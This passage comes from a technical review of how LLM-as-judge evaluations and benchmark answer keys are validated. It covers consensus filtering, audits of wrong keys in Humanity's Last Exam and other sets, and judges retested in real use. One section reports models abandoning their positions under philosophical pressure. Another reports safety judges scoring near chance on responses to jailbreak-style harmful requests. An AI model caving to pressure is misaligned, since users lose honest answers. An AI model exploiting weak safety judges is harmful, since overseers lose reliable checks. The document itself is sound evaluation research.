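| One point apart | 46.5% | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Two or more points apart | 45% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Why it changed: all messages | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
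| Identical | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 would have scored 0.87 on what changed in the code if the gold set had included only unanimous messages, more than twice its 0.41 on all the messages. On why the code changed, the same filter would have lowered its score from 0.75 to 0.58. He and colleagues attribute low scores on the unanimous messages to a lopsided distribution of ratings, which lowers alpha as well as kappa.

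GPT-4 appears to beat people at judging the reasons for a change, scoring 0.75 against their 0.69 overall and 0.63 against their 0.40 on the most disputed messages. Much of this lead arises because GPT-4 was compared with a median, while people were compared with one another. A median is easier to agree with because it smooths out individual quirks. For example, if any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, each rater's scores will correlate at about 0.65 with the average of five others. In a fairer comparison, where people are also compared with a median, they are slightly ahead overall, and GPT-4's lead on disputed messages shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. When GPT-4 is instead compared with individual raters, it still has a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 on those messages.

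Sorting items by disagreement creates a further distortion, because the raters whose split put an item in the disputed group are bound to agree poorly on it. An outside judge is not affected in this way. In a collection of code summaries with three ratings each, GPT-4-turbo was 0.43 ahead of people on the most disputed items when judging whether a summary covered the content. He and colleagues then treated one rater as the judge and used only the other two to pick out the disputed items. That rater led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items, so its lead is not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

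The same effect puts the judge at a disadvantage on unanimous items, where human agreement is perfect by definition. When He and colleagues left each person's own rating out of the sorting, human agreement on unanimous messages fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why, but GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

In all three collections, the best judge from the original evaluation scored below the fairer human baseline overall, although in the smallest one the difference could have been due to chance. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently outperform the original judges, although they are far better at solving problems. That would make sense if matching a panel's taste in commit messages depends little on problem-solving ability.

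### Disputes about where a category begins

Model judges and human annotators can also have trouble with the same boundary. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that nobody can know anything for certain. GPT-4o judged whether each model had held its position, partly given way or fully given way. A human annotator labelled 152 of these responses, and a second labelled 30 of those.

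The two people disagreed on ten of the 30 responses, and nine of those disagreements were about whether the model had given way at all. The judge and the first annotator disagreed on 58 of the 152, with 34 disagreements about the same question. Only four of the 58 were between "held" and "fully given way", compared with about ten if the verdicts had been random in the same proportions. The disagreements therefore cluster around the boundaries, though less strongly than the raw count suggests.

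Au and Noronha compared two people and the judge on whether a model had given way at all in the same 30 responses. Kappa was 0.40 between the two people and between 0.41 and 0.47 between the people and the judge. They conclude that the main problem is ambiguity near the boundary, not a systematic failure of the judge. Thirty responses are too few to establish this, since the 95% interval for the kappa between the two people runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.73. The kappas could also be similar if the judge and the people erred on different responses.

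The main results depend on this boundary. The judge rated one small model, Ministral 8B, as giving way at least partly on 87% of questions but fully on only 12%. Dropping the disputed responses from the validation set would raise measured agreement, but the judge would still have to classify similar responses to produce the 87% figure.

### The case for dropping disputed items

Accuracy is undefined for an item that has no right answer. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman defend filtering on this ground. They argue that hard cases are useful for developing a theory of language, but that a fair comparison between algorithms should use only cases the current theory can settle, and that researchers could add others as the theory improves. They contrast language with medicine, where even a patient who is very hard to diagnose presumably has some true condition.

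This argument justifies removing ambiguous items, but annotator disagreement does not show whether an item is ambiguous or merely difficult. Proofs and financial calculations resemble the medical case more than the linguistic one, because a right answer often exists even when three graders miss it. If half of the dropped 14% in the earlier example had right answers, 93% of the items would have them, and the judge's accuracy on those items would lie between 83.2% and 90.8%. An expert with more time could settle some of the dropped items and return them to the set.

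The defence also requires people to apply the score only to clear cases. A judge in use has no panel of annotators to remove ambiguous cases, and it will usually give a verdict on them. He et al. recommend claiming that a judge can replace people only for the kinds of item on which it has proved reliable, and keeping human review for disputed items.

### Scoring disputed items

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose scoring models against the full distribution of human labels. One way is to measure cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to labels that people actually chose:

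cross-entropy = −Σ (share of people choosing a label) × ln(model's probability for that label)

If 60% of people accept an answer and 40% reject it, a judge that gives those same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.67. A judge that is 99% sure of acceptance has a worse cross-entropy, 1.85, although both would match the majority label. Estimating the human shares takes many raters, since even with 50 people and an even split, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Scoring judges against these shares suits ambiguous items better than difficult ones. If 40% of people reject a correct proof because they misunderstand it, a judge that is certain the proof is correct will get a poor score.

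He and colleagues offer a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which compares the judge with individual raters instead of a median. Random scoring earns 0, and a judge as close to the raters as they are to one another earns 1. Each item's weight is

weight = average distance of random scores from the ratings − average distance between raters

or zero if the result is negative. If all five scores are equally common in the collection, an item with ratings of 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2.0, one with ratings of 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one with ratings of 1, 3 and 5 has no weight. This works as a gradual consensus filter. The most disputed half of the commit messages, when rated on why the code changed, contributes only 17% of the weight. He and colleagues therefore advise reporting the score beside separate results for each level of agreement.

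A simpler approach is to accept several answers on items where informed people split, but this makes guesses more likely to count as correct. In the study of philosophical pressure, the judge matched the annotator exactly on 62% of responses and was within one category on 97%. But a judge that always chose the middle category, "partly given way", would be within one category every time. Extra answers should therefore count only on the items where people chose them.

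Evaluators could also earn credit for abstaining. If a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.7, an evaluator should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 70%. However, an evaluator that abstained on every item would score 70%. Giving the credit only on disputed items prevents this, but reports should still state the share of abstentions, because fingerprint examiners' error rates depended heavily on how inconclusive answers were treated.

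The easiest remedy is to report how many items of each kind the filter removed. Given the counts that Krumdick and colleagues published, a judge that was right on 90% of the kept answers in both subjects could be right on anywhere from 76% to 92% of all the finance answers, but only from 85.5% to 90.5% of all the mathematics and reasoning answers. Publishing each annotator's labels too, as He and colleagues recommend, would let other researchers find the items that annotators disagreed on and test the judge on them.

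## Audits of answer keys, and why errors gather in the hardest questions

Removing every disputed item from a gold set can still leave wrong answers that nobody questioned. Since 2025, researchers have checked the keys of several sets of hard questions. They have focused mostly on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI that covers more than a hundred subjects. HLE tests models that answer questions, and its organisers use a language-model judge to compare each answer with the key. If the key is wrong, even a judge that compares them perfectly will reject correct answers.

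### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it used its search agent and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's exact figure for contradicted answers as 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. That margin excludes the larger uncertainty about how to classify the answers that depend on interpretation.

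One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key was oganesson, but laboratories have made only five atoms of it, and chemists predict that it would be a solid. Another question asked what researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the answer in the key was nectar. The question's author said that several papers had recorded this, and ruled out three other options because they exist only in New Zealand, which has no snakeflies. FutureHouse could not find any record of adult snakeflies eating nectar.

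The exam's organisers also ran two rounds of checks before release, each on a sample of 300 questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Expert reviewers checked the answers, and the question writers could reply to objections. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with faults similar to those found. The second round gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. In response to FutureHouse, the organisers also reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, where the rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's.

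In February 2026, a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team combined the opinions of outside experts with repeated attempts by several leading models, and its own specialists made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on every attempt at 98 of 202 text-only physics questions from the exam. Physicists examined those 98 in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and found a faulty question or key in 86. In four others the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the remaining eight the model had made a real mistake.

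### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 300, all subjects | Disagreement after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Disagreement under the multi-reviewer process | About 18% |
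| Phan and colleagues | The same subset | An objection from any one reviewer | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any revision, including to the worked solution | 46% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 in physics that a strong model always missed | A faulty question or key | 88% |

The 46% is the easiest to misread, because Zhai and colleagues counted a question as revised even if they had corrected only its worked solution, which has no effect on scoring. Their test results give an estimate of how many revisions did affect scoring. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on all the text-only questions. If its score on the others stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. Four other models' results also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. The share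 of wrong keys must be lower, since some changes only repaired the question's wording or notation.

The 689 uncertain questions partly reflect which experts were available. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and miscellaneous subjects make up 22% of the exam, and the researchers put doubtful questions in those fields into the uncertain group.

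FutureHouse and the exam's organisers used different standards of proof. FutureHouse checked answers against published literature, but the organisers deliberately included findings from contributors' own experiments, which may not be in any paper. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Both sides had an interest in the result, since the organisers were defending their exam and FutureHouse was demonstrating its search tools.

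Auditors make mistakes too, and are likely to make more on hard questions. Phan and colleagues report several cases where one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some of the seven-point difference between their two rules probably comes from mistaken objections, though some could come from correct objections that other reviewers did not share.

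Together, the audits suggest that roughly 15% to 30% of the exam's questions had a fault that could change a score. The rate in physics was probably higher. Ansari and colleagues found 86 faulty questions among the 202 in physics, which is 43% even if all 104 they did not examine were sound.

### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

Few people can check a question at the edge of a specialist field, and those who can are busy. The exam's reviewers had graduate degrees but did not have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. By comparison, marking a Hard2Verify solution took 90 minutes on average. After the exam's release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full.

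The organisers also accepted questions only if leading models failed them. Up to six models attempted each question. All of them had to fail an exact-answer question, and at most one could succeed on a multiple-choice question. This rule keeps the exam hard, but it also lets through nearly every question with a wrong key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that a share *w* of submitted questions have wrong keys. Models match a wrong key with probability *m* and solve a sound question with probability *s*. Then

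share of wrong keys among the surviving questions = w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − s)]

The table assumes 1,000 submitted questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and a 2% chance that models match a wrong key.

| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Wrong keys as a share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 49 | 51% |
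| 99% | 9.5 | 49 | 84% |

The filter raises the share of wrong keys by removing sound questions, and it removes more of them as models improve. A set that starts with 5% wrong keys could end up with about 21%, or with more than half if the models are good enough. The chance that a model's answer matches a wrong key has much less effect. Raising that chance from 2% to 20%, as might happen with multiple-choice questions, would lower the share of wrong keys only from about 21% to 17%.

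The denominator of the formula is the share of all submissions that pass the filter. The exam's organisers reported over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed, which puts this share at about 19%. At that rate, wrong keys in 3% of attempts would make up about 16% of the questions that passed, and wrong keys in 5.5% would make up about 29%. Contributors could therefore have been right about 95% of the time and still produced error rates like those in the audits.

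This is only a rough estimate, because many attempts may have been new versions of the same question. Reviewers also removed some faulty questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, shows that review reduced the 13,000 submissions to 6,000 candidates, from which the 2,500 public questions came.

Authors could also introduce errors by rewording a question until every model failed, since they might stop at a version that was wrong or unclear. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, and a question that models answered correctly could not qualify. FutureHouse blamed this incentive for "gotcha" questions that confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

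Faulty keys will also account for a growing share of the questions models miss on an unfiltered test as the models become very good at it. Ansari and colleagues also checked 100 questions from UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate exercises. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 22 of them on every attempt. Of those 22 questions, 18 were faulty, graders had wrongly rejected the model's answers to three, and the model had made a real mistake on one.

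Using the same procedure, the physicists found faults in at least 13% of their sample from PHYBench, 18% from UGPhysics and 26% from PRISM-Physics, compared with 43% of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Questions in the first three sets mostly come from existing exercises and examinations or are about as difficult. The higher rate in Humanity's Last Exam fits the theory that filtering concentrates errors, but its questions are also more specialised, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to filtering.

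### Errors in other test sets

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites Epoch's review of 350 of these problems. An AI-assisted check in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. After human review, Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12 in June, so it found errors in 42% of the 350.

In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 and excluded one. Some repairs only added a missing assumption, so the share of wrong answers in the key is probably below 60%. The repairs still raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 61% to 87%.

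The same team could not see the official answers to CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, so its physicists derived their own. Graded against those answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on 56 questions in their original wording, whereas its published score on the full set of 70 was 32%. Even if it had failed all 14 unaudited questions, it would have scored 66% overall. The official key or grading must have rejected many answers that the physicists considered correct. Ansari and colleagues think differences in evaluation explain most of the gap.

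Wrong keys also turn up in easier sets. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong reference answers for 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions they took from MT-Bench, which is far less demanding than FrontierMath. With only 40 questions, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 24% to 53%. Researchers had used these references to validate judges, so they will have counted some correct judgments as errors.

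*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, which tests whether models can calculate clinical scores from patients' notes. Five copies of an AI auditor reviewed each of the 1,047 test answers, and at least four copies flagged 279 of them (27%) as suspicious. The original answers contained details misread from the notes and mistakes in combining those details into a score. The 279 flagged answers are only suspected errors, and copies of one auditor can wrongly flag the same answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five separate experts. Physicians adjudicated labels in a later phase of the project.

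### Whether faulty questions are really harder

The audits show high error rates in hard sets, but a wrong key also makes a question look hard. This problem affects the largest comparison of errors with difficulty, which Paquin and Jain made for MMLU in September 2026. They matched their difficulty estimates with MMLU-Redux, an earlier project in which people rechecked part of the test. Of the 5,984 questions covered by both, the reviewers had flagged 374 (6.25%). These had a mean difficulty of +1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others, a gap of nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation.

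Errors scattered at random over easy and hard questions could produce the two-unit gap in difficulty that Paquin and Jain found. Suppose an average model has a 70% chance of answering a four-option question correctly. If the key marks a wrong option as correct, the model has perhaps a 10% chance of matching it. The question's estimated difficulty in the Rasch model would then rise from −0.85 to +2.20, a jump of about three units, although the question itself has not changed. The average effect would be smaller because not every flagged question has a wrong key, but the comparison still cannot show that errors are more common in questions that are really hard.

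MMLU-Redux flagged errors in 4.7% of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and in 7.0% of questions in other subjects. This does not fit well with the idea that technical difficulty causes errors. People who write technical questions may make fewer mistakes because they can calculate the answer. The people who rechecked the test may also have missed errors in technical questions that they could not solve.

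Correcting a question and retesting the same models gives better evidence, because the second score no longer depends on the faulty key. Zhai and colleagues published the scores needed for this comparison. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes they changed 26% of the text-only questions.

| Model | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, repaired version | All other questions |
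|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

The faulty questions looked much harder than the rest in their original form. After repair, they were at least as easy as the rest for all four models, and much easier for Grok. The exam's filter would produce this pattern, because an easy question could pass it only if the answer key was wrong.

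Two features of the audit could exaggerate how easy the repaired questions are. Models suggested some of the repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. The other questions include the uncertain group, and any undiscovered errors there would lower the scores in the last column. These problems would have to be severe to hide that the repaired questions were in fact much harder than the others. Faulty questions are concentrated among those with the lowest scores, but much of their apparent difficulty comes from the faults.

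One of the repairs shows how an easy question can look hard. Some systems speed up text generation by having a small model draft words for a larger model to accept or reject. The question was how often the larger model should accept the draft if the same model does both jobs. The key put the rate below 100%, because different hardware operations can produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

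### Finding faulty items from response patterns

Exam designers have long looked for questions that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones. Suppose strong models choose the right answer to a four-option question 90% of the time and weak models 50% of the time. If the key marks a wrong option as correct, and mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, strong models will match the key about 3% of the time and weak models about 17%. Reviewers can use this reversal to find keys that are probably wrong, even if they don't know the right answers.

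The model Paquin and Jain fitted does not allow such reversals, so a question with a wrong key appears very hard or nearly useless for telling models apart. The method also fails on questions that no model can solve. Strong and weak models both rarely match the key on these questions, whether it is right or wrong, so response patterns help least with the questions that people find hardest to check.

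A simpler approach is to examine the questions that a very strong model consistently gets wrong. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of the 98 physics questions they checked this way. However, this kind of audit misses questions where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because nobody examines them.

Removing questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed is enough to explain why its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The original score, on 202 questions, is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers, and dividing that by the 116 questions left after the audit gives 82%. The removals may all have been justified, but a fair estimate of the model's accuracy would also require checking a sample of the 104 questions that it had answered correctly at least once.

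Other signals of faulty questions are weaker. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for them using the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. Experts had rechecked 373 MMLU questions and found nine faulty, of which each signal caught two to four. That was better than inspecting questions at random, but it would miss most of the errors. Zhai and colleagues found that repairing faulty wording raised models' stated confidence by about 2 to 11 points on average, a shift that is unlikely to be large enough to identify individual questions reliably.

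Auditors can also look for contradictions within the benchmark. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined RuleArena Tax, in which a program had calculated the official answers. Under the instructions, the amount on one line of the form could not fall below zero, but the program omitted this rule. Adding it changed 27 of the 300 answers. In a test about how much property a debtor can protect from creditors, the audit found a final answer that exceeded the maximum recorded at an earlier step. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which.

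### How a wrong key changes an evaluator's score

Suppose that an evaluator gives one of two verdicts on each item, and that its errors are unrelated to those in the key. If its true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the key's entries are wrong, the two will match when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fifth of the answer key is wrong, an evaluator that is right 95% of the time will score 77%. A less accurate evaluator loses less. One that is right 55% of the time will score 53%, so the difference between the two shrinks from 40 points to 24. An evaluator that is right 40% of the time will score 44%, which is higher than its true accuracy.

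Wrong keys can also create the appearance of a spectrum effect. Suppose an evaluator is 95% accurate on both easy and hard items, but 2% of the easy keys and 20% of the hard keys are wrong. It will score 93% on the easy items and 77% on the hard ones. This 16-point drop is as large as the overstatement in the earlier worked example of case mix.

An evaluator's score also limits how many of the key's labels can be wrong. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, with e below half, and these errors are independent of the evaluator's, even a perfect evaluator will score only 1 − e on average. Norman and colleagues measured 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench, so no more than about 4% of JudgeBench's labels are wrong, unless Gemini shares the errors. JudgeBench's selection rule probably helped keep errors low, since it excluded any question with a wrong key that GPT-4o never matched.

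The damage is more uneven when a judge reads answers to questions and the key records each question's right answer. A wrong key labels correct answers as wrong, but most wrong answers keep their proper label because few of them match the key. The table shows a perfect judge's measured specificity, assuming that no wrong answer matches a wrong key. The judge's measured sensitivity is 100% throughout.

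| Questions with wrong keys | Share of questions the author answers correctly | Perfect judge's measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 93% |
| 5% | 90% | 69% |
| 20% | 60% | 77% |
| 20% | 90% | 36% |

These figures can be worked out from 100 answers by the stronger author to questions of which five have wrong keys. The author makes ten real mistakes. It also answers an average of 4.5 of the five faulty questions correctly, and the key counts those answers as wrong. The perfect judge rejects the ten mistakes and accepts the rest, so it appears to catch only 10 of 14.5 wrong answers. Researchers who find that a judge misses more errors by strong authors should therefore first check whether a sample of those errors are real.

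Errors that the judge and the key share have the opposite effect. Let *q* be the probability that the judge agrees with the key when the key is wrong. With two possible verdicts,

measured accuracy − true accuracy = e(2q − 1)

The score is too high if the judge agrees with more than half of the key's errors, and too low if it agrees with fewer. If a fifth of the key is wrong and the judge repeats every one of those errors but makes no others, it will score 100% even though its true accuracy is 80%.

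One of FutureHouse's examples shows how people and models can make the same error. A question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long an opened single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable in a sterile environment. The key gave one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard as applying that limit only to vials, and concluded that the ampoule should be used immediately. AI research tools often gave the same answer as the key, and FutureHouse traced the confusion to a misleading slide in an online presentation. A judge that relied on the slide would have been scored as correct for a wrong answer.

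How a gold set is built affects which kind of error it contains. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam removed most wrong keys that matched the answers of the leading models of 2024, so the remaining errors will mostly make good evaluators look worse. A key that models wrote or helped to repair is more likely to contain errors that a model judge will repeat.

Answer-key errors with a single cause can also determine which of two evaluators scores higher. In RuleArena Tax, a system that followed the instructions would have been marked wrong on all 27 affected answers. An otherwise identical system that made the same omission as the program would have matched the key on all 27 and scored 9 points higher.

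## Validated judges checked again on the cases where they are used

The most direct way to check a validation score is to measure the judge again on the cases or decisions it is used for. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on several gold sets, and even between these sets, some judges moved by as many as 14 places. Few studies have gone on to test a judge in actual use, and in most of those, case difficulty was not the only thing that changed.

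### Picking the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write several answers to the same prompt and use a judge to pick the best one, which is called best-of-n selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as the judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Each prompt had four answers from closely related Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores released with the data. Landesberg says teams often accept a correlation of about 0.5 as a sign that a judge is safe to use.

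Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall figure combines this with how well the judge can tell which prompts received good answers in general:

overall correlation = √(B₁ × B₂) × (correlation between prompt averages) + √(W₁ × W₂) × (correlation within prompts)

B₁ and B₂ are the between-prompt shares of variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores, and W₁ and W₂ are the within-prompt shares. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The second term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from differences between prompts, so a judge could have reached it without being able to tell which answer to a prompt was best.

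Landesberg measured the value of the judge's choices as the share of the possible gain that they recovered:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5 recovered 21.0%, partly because similar models give answers of similar quality, which are hard to rank. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

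The scoring method was another reason. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied, and ties for first place were broken at random. Landesberg then asked GPT-5 directly which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Recovery on these pairs was 21.1% with separate scores and 61.2% with direct comparison. The pairs included 500 with an unhelpful answer, which raised both figures. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not show. Its accuracy in direct comparisons still depended on difficulty, ranging from 66% when the answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart.

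Direct comparison did not always help. In small trials where judges compared all six pairs of four answers, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. The 79.8% is puzzling because GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% with separate scores on the main set. Scaled to 40 prompts, the main result's margin of error is about 25 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The prompts or the reference scores probably differed in some way, and the 21.0% may not be typical of GPT-5.

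Other judges did much better on the original task. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and it recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. Landesberg took the reference scores as given and called them proxies for true quality, so GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it favors the same kinds of responses as the people or models that produced those scores. In a separate test on 300 prompts from RewardBench2, a gold set for reward models, recovery was 86.7%.

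### Safety judges on responses that look harmful

Safety researchers send harmful requests to a model and use a judge to decide whether each response is harmful. Judges built for this purpose had agreed closely with people in earlier validations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of these judges again, using responses that four open models gave to 100 harmful requests in tests designed to get past their safeguards. People rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

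On a balanced set of 2,746 responses, many of the judges' results were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's, although the requests were made in the same way. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have fixed this. Another judge, JailJudge, ranked a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the type of test.

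Accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. If so, ambiguity explains some of the variation, but their results do not show how much, because they grouped the requests by subject and not by how much people disagreed about the responses.

How the researchers chose responses probably explains much of the contrast with earlier validations. People labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, because most of the others would have been plain refusals. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the audit, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. On responses that three of the four audited judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%.

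This selection is roughly the reverse of consensus filtering, since it removes easy cases instead of disputed ones. If 10% of all responses were flagged, and a judge classified 57% of those and 99% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 95%. The high accuracy found in validation and the low accuracy found in the audit could therefore both be correct. The audit's figure is more relevant to a safety test, which reports the share of requests that produced a flagged response.

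Some of the apparent errors may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. A judge that looked for usable information would have disagreed with them without misreading the response.

The researchers propose using an "easy-to-judge" subset of 41 requests, on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. They report the average for all 100 requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another. If each request counts equally, the judges' accuracy on the 59 requests left out was about 48% or 41%, depending on which average is correct.

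Even the 70% is probably too high, because the researchers chose these requests by how accurate the judges were on the same responses. The balanced set has about 27 responses per request. If the ranking used that set and all the requests were equally easy, picking the 41 with the highest accuracy would still raise the average from 57% to between 61% and 66% by chance. Using only this subset would make safety tests more reliable, but they would not cover the requests that are hardest to judge.

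### Answers from newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker models, then tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, with all three training methods.

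The new answers could be harder to judge, or just unfamiliar. The reverse experiment helps to separate these explanations. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers also lost accuracy on the weaker models' answers, but they lost less. If unfamiliar answers cost a judge *f* points in either direction, and strong models' answers are *d* points harder, then

loss when moving from weak to strong answers = f + d

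loss when moving from strong to weak answers = f − d

Both losses were positive and the first was larger, so *f* > *d* > 0. Both explanations therefore seem to be right, with unfamiliarity having the larger effect on these judges. A judge with no special training may be less sensitive to unfamiliarity.

The second result also partly contradicts the general pattern of decline. Judges trained on newer answers often did as well on older answers as judges trained on the older ones, and sometimes better. However, all the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, so a gold set that reuses training questions will overstate their accuracy on new questions.

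Changes that should make no difference can also affect a judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. In preliminary experiments, changes to an answer's formatting, wording or length affected accuracy. Formatting would hardly make an answer harder for a person to judge, so a fall in accuracy on new cases does not always mean they are more difficult.

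### Fifty agreements about the EU AI Act

One recent check of a judge on the cases it was used for found no errors. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, ran a competition in which eight AI systems answered 110 questions about the European Union's AI Act. GPT-5.4 marked each answer pass or fail on up to five written criteria, and repeated this three times. It also judged whether the tone was suitable. A person then reviewed 50 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

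The reviewers' sample deliberately included 26 "informative" verdicts. In 24 of these, the judge failed the answer in all three runs. In the other two, its verdict changed between runs, and one of those two was about tone. The table gives the lowest true rate of agreement compatible with each result at 95% confidence, if each group is treated as a random sample.

| Verdicts | Agreement | Lowest compatible rate |
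|---|---|---|
| All | 50 of 50 | 94% |
| Informative | 26 of 26 | 89% |
| Correctness, not chosen as informative | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Correctness, on questions rated hard (estimated number) | 8 of 8 | 69% |
| Judge contradicted itself | 2 of 2 | 22% |

The estimate of eight assumes that hard questions made up about 23% of the 35 correctness verdicts in the sample, the same as their share of the criteria. The 22% figure means that the sample provides almost no evidence about criteria on which the judge's verdicts vary.

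The perfect score also depended on luck. In both contradictory cases, the judge passed the answer twice and failed it once, and the reviewer thought it should pass. Virgolin and colleagues drew one of the three verdicts at random for each case, so the chance of drawing a pass in both was 4/9, or 44%. Two fails would have reduced agreement to 48 out of 50.

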